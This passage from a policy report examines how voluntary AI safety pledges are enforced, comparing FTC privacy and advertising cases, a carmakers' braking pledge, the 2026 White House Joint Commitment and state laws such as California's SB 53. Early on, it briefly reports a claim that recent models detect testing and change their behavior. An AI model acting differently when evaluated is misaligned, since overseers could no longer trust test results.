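More recent assessments cover AI companies' safety practices in general. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. The eight White House commitments do not include such a promise, so the grades are weak evidence of whether a company kept them. The index is also limited because the reviewers relied largely on public disclosures and only five companies completed the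 institute's survey.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, considered the White House commitments together with the Seoul pledge and companies' own safety policies. He rated their accountability "failing" because outsiders learn only what companies disclose, companies do not have to justify their decisions before any forum, and no outside body can impose consequences. The rating is one person's judgment, and the claim about consequences is too strong if a deception case can succeed. His point about disclosure is stronger. Rost adds that recent models can detect testing and change their behavior, so even complete test results might be misleading.

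### The reporting duty in Biden's executive order

For a time, the federal government could demand some of the missing information. Biden's AI order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, red-teaming results and measures to protect model weights. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for those trained mainly on biological data.

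The reporting duty therefore covered two subjects on which Wang and colleagues found little public evidence, but it was much narrower than the commitments. Most of the 16 signatories probably trained no model large enough to report, and the duty did not cover watermarks, bounties or research on societal risks. Developers had to hand over their test results, but the order set no standard that the results had to meet.

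The order also did not require anyone to publish the companies' reports, so customers and researchers could not compare them with the companies' public statements, though officials might have noticed a mismatch. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, praised the government as "admirably transparent" about agencies' progress on their own tasks in the first 90 days under the order, but that information did not help outsiders check on a company.

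The duty lasted less than 15 months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro nine weeks after Trump revoked the order, so it no longer had to give the government its test results. California's SB 53 has since introduced what Rost describes as the first mandatory incident reports for frontier models. The state can learn from these reports that something has gone wrong, but not that a company skipped its outside testing.

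## How other industry pledges are enforced

Some voluntary pledges in other industries have proved easier to enforce than the White House commitments, and at least one worked without enforcement. Three useful comparisons are a privacy program for European data, an advertising code that Google claimed to follow, and a carmakers' promise about automatic brakes. They differ in how definite the promise was, who checked compliance, who could punish a breach, and what resulted.

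### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

EU law restricts companies from sending personal data to countries whose privacy protections the European Commission considers too weak. In 2000 the Commission and the US government agreed on Safe Harbor, a program that let participating American companies receive personal data from the EU. Members had to certify to the US Department of Commerce every year that they followed seven privacy principles, and to declare this publicly. The department kept a public list of members. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC had assured the European Commission that it would treat false claims of compliance as deception.

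The FTC brought 39 Safe Harbor cases, the first in 2009. Most were simple. In January 2014, for example, twelve companies, including BitTorrent and three National Football League teams, settled charges that they had claimed to be current members after letting their certification lapse. The FTC only had to compare each company's privacy policy with the Commerce Department's list, not show that anyone had mishandled data. The companies agreed not to misrepresent their membership again and paid no fine.

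Even so, checking was weak. In 2008, the consultancy Galexia found 206 companies that falsely claimed on their websites to be members. The FTC had not yet brought a case. Private checkers were not always reliable either. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, told the public that it reviewed its customers every year. In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the review more than 1,000 times, and the company agreed to pay $200,000.

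The EU's top court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 because of US government surveillance. Privacy Shield replaced it in 2016, and the court struck that down too in 2020. Under both programs, a company that left had to keep protecting the data it had received as a member for as long as it held that data. Privacy Shield also required the company to confirm this to the Commerce Department every year. The FTC alleged that RagingWire, a data-center company, had let its certification lapse and had failed to follow the program's rules while it was a member. The case ended in a settlement in 2020.

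These cases support the central legal argument about the commitments, because the FTC used Section 5 against companies that had made a voluntary promise and misled people about keeping it. The closest AI equivalent of a typical Safe Harbor case would be a company that falsely claimed to have signed the commitments. But a case against a signatory that skipped its outside testing would be much harder to prove, because no public list would show the omission.

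Safe Harbor members also gained the right to import European data, and their business partners relied on the certification, so it was easy to see why a false claim mattered. The White House commitments give signatories no legal right.

### The advertising code in Google's Safari case

In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC charges about Apple's Safari browser. Safari's default settings blocked most tracking cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow a person from site to site. Google told Safari users that these settings would keep them out of its ad tracking. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, found that Google was placing the cookies anyway. Safari accepted cookies from a site after the user submitted a form there, and Google's code sent an invisible form that Safari treated as the user's.

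Two of the FTC's three charges concerned what Google had told Safari users about cookies and targeted ads. The third concerned Google's statement that it followed the Network Advertising Initiative's code, which requires members of that trade group to disclose how they collect and use data. The FTC alleged that this statement was false because Google had not disclosed what it was doing in Safari.

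The code therefore gave the FTC an additional charge, but Google had to pay a penalty only because it was already under an FTC order. In 2011 it had settled a case about Buzz, a social network built into Gmail. The Buzz order barred Google from misrepresenting how much control users had over their data or how well it adhered to privacy, security or other compliance programs. Each of the three Safari charges alleged a violation of that order.

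The case is a good precedent for treating "we follow this code" as a factual claim that can be false. It also confirms that, for most signatories, a first deception case over the commitments would probably bring an order but no fine. Google may be an exception, because the Buzz order runs into the 2030s and its clause on compliance programs covers government-sponsored programs. If Google falsely claimed to be keeping the White House commitments, the FTC could argue that it had violated the order and seek penalties immediately. Google would reply that a list of voluntary promises is not a compliance program and that the order is about privacy, and no court has considered the point.

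The penalty was also small. Google had revenue of about $50 billion that year, so $22.5 million was less than four hours' income.

### The carmakers' pledge on automatic braking

In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new light vehicles in the United States by September 2022. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. The two organizations said the pledge would bring the brakes to market up to three years faster than a regulation would. Safety advocates had wanted a binding rule instead.

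The pledge set a deadline, a vehicle type and a minimum test-track result. In practice, "nearly all" meant at least 95% of a company's production. NHTSA and the IIHS published each carmaker's figures every year, so anyone could see which companies were behind. In the first report, in 2017, only four of the 20 had the system on more than half of their new vehicles. By December 2023, the IIHS reported, all 20 had met the target for light vehicles.

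No one could have fined a carmaker for missing the automatic braking target, but other factors probably encouraged the companies to meet it. The technology already existed, buyers wanted it, and the IIHS considered it in the safety awards that carmakers use in their advertising. NHTSA could also have required the brakes if the companies had not installed them. Some companies would have installed them anyway, so it is hard to tell how much difference the pledge itself made.

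The promised standard was modest, however. The IIHS tests behind it ran at 12 and 25 miles per hour and did not involve pedestrians. Congress told NHTSA in 2021 to write a binding rule. The agency's 2024 rule requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark, and it gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. A carmaker that breaks a federal safety standard faces recalls and civil penalties.

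As with the AI commitments, the government negotiated the braking pledge with most of the leading companies and presented it as faster than legislation. But officials can count the cars that have automatic brakes and test the brakes on a track, while there is no agreed test for whether a company has red-teamed a model well enough. The commitment on public reports comes closest to being this easy to check. An agency could have published a yearly table of which signatories had released a report for each new model, but the White House never did so.

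| Pledge | How definite it was | Who checked it | Who could punish a breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield | Yearly certification to published principles | The Commerce Department kept a list; the FTC and researchers compared it with companies' claims | The FTC | Dozens of settlements, mostly over false claims of membership |
| Network Advertising Initiative code | Members had to disclose their data practices | The trade group, though an outside researcher caught Google | The FTC, with a penalty because of an earlier order | Google paid $22.5 million |
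| Automatic braking | A date, a share of vehicles and a track test | NHTSA and the IIHS, every year | Nobody | All 20 carmakers met the light-vehicle target |
| White House AI commitments | A few definite promises, many vague ones | Nobody in particular | Possibly the FTC and the states | No known enforcement case |

### Levine's conditions for self-regulation

A week after the second group of companies signed the commitments, Samuel Levine, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, discussed AI self-regulation in a speech but did not mention the commitments. He gave the speech, *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (Levine, 2023), to the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body that hears complaints about misleading advertisements. He was speaking for himself, not the agency.

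Levine argued that self-regulation can succeed only if it has clear policy objectives, an independent institution that develops and enforces the rules, and a legal framework with an outside enforcer such as the FTC. He called the last condition critical and cited online privacy as evidence. In 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a privacy law, and the industry stepped up its efforts to regulate itself. Less than 18 months later the agency dropped the request, and those efforts collapsed. The FTC asked for legislation again in 2012, but Congress had still not passed it when Levine spoke, and he called the earlier choices "grave mistakes".

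Levine cited the National Advertising Division as a success. It has one clear aim, truthful advertising, and the FTC had spent years establishing what that requires. Companies also have a reason to report each other, because a competitor's false advertisement costs them sales. He saw neither advantage in AI. People did not agree on basic questions such as how developers should report vulnerabilities, and companies were "racing in lockstep" to collect more data instead of challenging one another.

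The commitments fail his second condition because no institution runs them. They partly meet the third, because Section 5 applies to false statements about them but sets no standard for testing. The braking pledge is a partial counterexample to his argument, since it succeeded although nobody could enforce it. However, a regulator could have imposed a rule. That fits Levine's account of the privacy efforts, which were strongest when companies thought a law was coming.

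### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new pledge at the White House. It has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. All the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Trump published the two-page text, with a page of signatures, on his social network, Truth Social.

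Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways;
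2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The article also reported that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

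The Joint Commitment fixes one of the main defects of the 2023 document, which didn't assign anyone to check compliance. It is fairly easy to establish whether a company has hired an outside auditor or set up an independent board committee, but much harder to establish whether its internal controls are "robust". The auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, so customers and the public may learn little from them.

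The value of the audits also depends on the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor called for rules for the profession, arguing that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. TRUSTe's skipped reviews show that the worry is realistic. An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, and without a common standard, outsiders can't tell a lenient audit from a strict one.

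No one announced a way to enforce the pledge. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that the companies understood they had to police themselves. US courts generally do not enforce a promise merely because the person who made it has a moral duty to keep it, so this description does not make the pledge legally binding. Trump also said that he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI. That task is separate from checking whether the six companies have hired auditors.

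Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* points out that he left out the FTC. The omission has no legal effect, because the FTC's power to act against deception comes from Congress. Three days after the signing, Zweifel-Keegan, a commentator at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, wrote that the FTC can enforce such pledges and "will be watching" if companies fall short, but he did not explain the legal steps.

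A deception case would be easier to bring under the new pledge in some respects. The 2023 text refers only to "companies", but top executives signed this one, so the FTC could easily show who made the promise. The audits should also produce records that the agency could demand. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had said a few days earlier, while discussing AI agents, that "audit trails tell the real story". The agency would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers and counted as commercial speech. A company that had not yet hired an auditor could also say it was still looking for one.

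Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when the companies made the 2023 commitments, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She compared the accord to social media companies' promises a decade earlier to police themselves, and urged Congress to legislate. She was also skeptical of the FTC's investigation of AI companies because, by her account, Ferguson has said that only Trump decides what the agency does.

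If Khan is right about that, enforcement of the Joint Commitment depends on the president who arranged it. He might want to punish a company that embarrassed him by breaking its word, or he might protect companies he regards as essential to beating China. But an FTC more independent of the president would not guarantee enforcement either. Khan's FTC brought no known case over the 2023 commitments in the year and a half before she left.

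The libertarian Cato Institute was more favorable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" toward a self-regulatory standard, but added that other questions about governing advanced AI remained unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) took a position between Cato's and Khan's. It argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight, which is close to Levine's third condition. The history of the older pledges supports this argument, though a credible threat of regulation may sometimes be enough.

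### State laws that make safety promises binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some promises of this kind into legal duties. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

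The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they comply with their own framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it makes a forbidden statement, breaks its own framework, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

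These terms remove several obstacles that the FTC would face. California can seek a penalty without an earlier order and without showing that a statement affected what customers bought. A company that drops the outside testing planned in its framework without changing the framework violates the law, even if it sincerely intended to do the testing when it wrote the framework. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. Under the commitments, a company that names no outside tester might have used one without mentioning it.

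SB 53 may give the commitments some indirect force. If a large signatory told the public that it kept its White House promise of external red-teaming for biological weapons but had done no such testing, California could seek a penalty for a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The state would not need to treat the commitments as law. A false claim about watermarks or research on bias would usually fall outside this part of SB 53.

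The law also has weak points. Companies write their own frameworks, so a cautious legal department can keep the promises vague. Companies may also change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, although a company could commit several violations.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Under the amended law, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue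 developers that fail to make required reports or make false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike the White House commitments, the amended law also assigns oversight of the companies to a specific body, an office within the state's financial regulator.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. At the White House two months after the signing, six companies voluntarily pledged to undergo outside audits. The Illinois law will require audits of any of the six that it covers, even if they withdraw that pledge.
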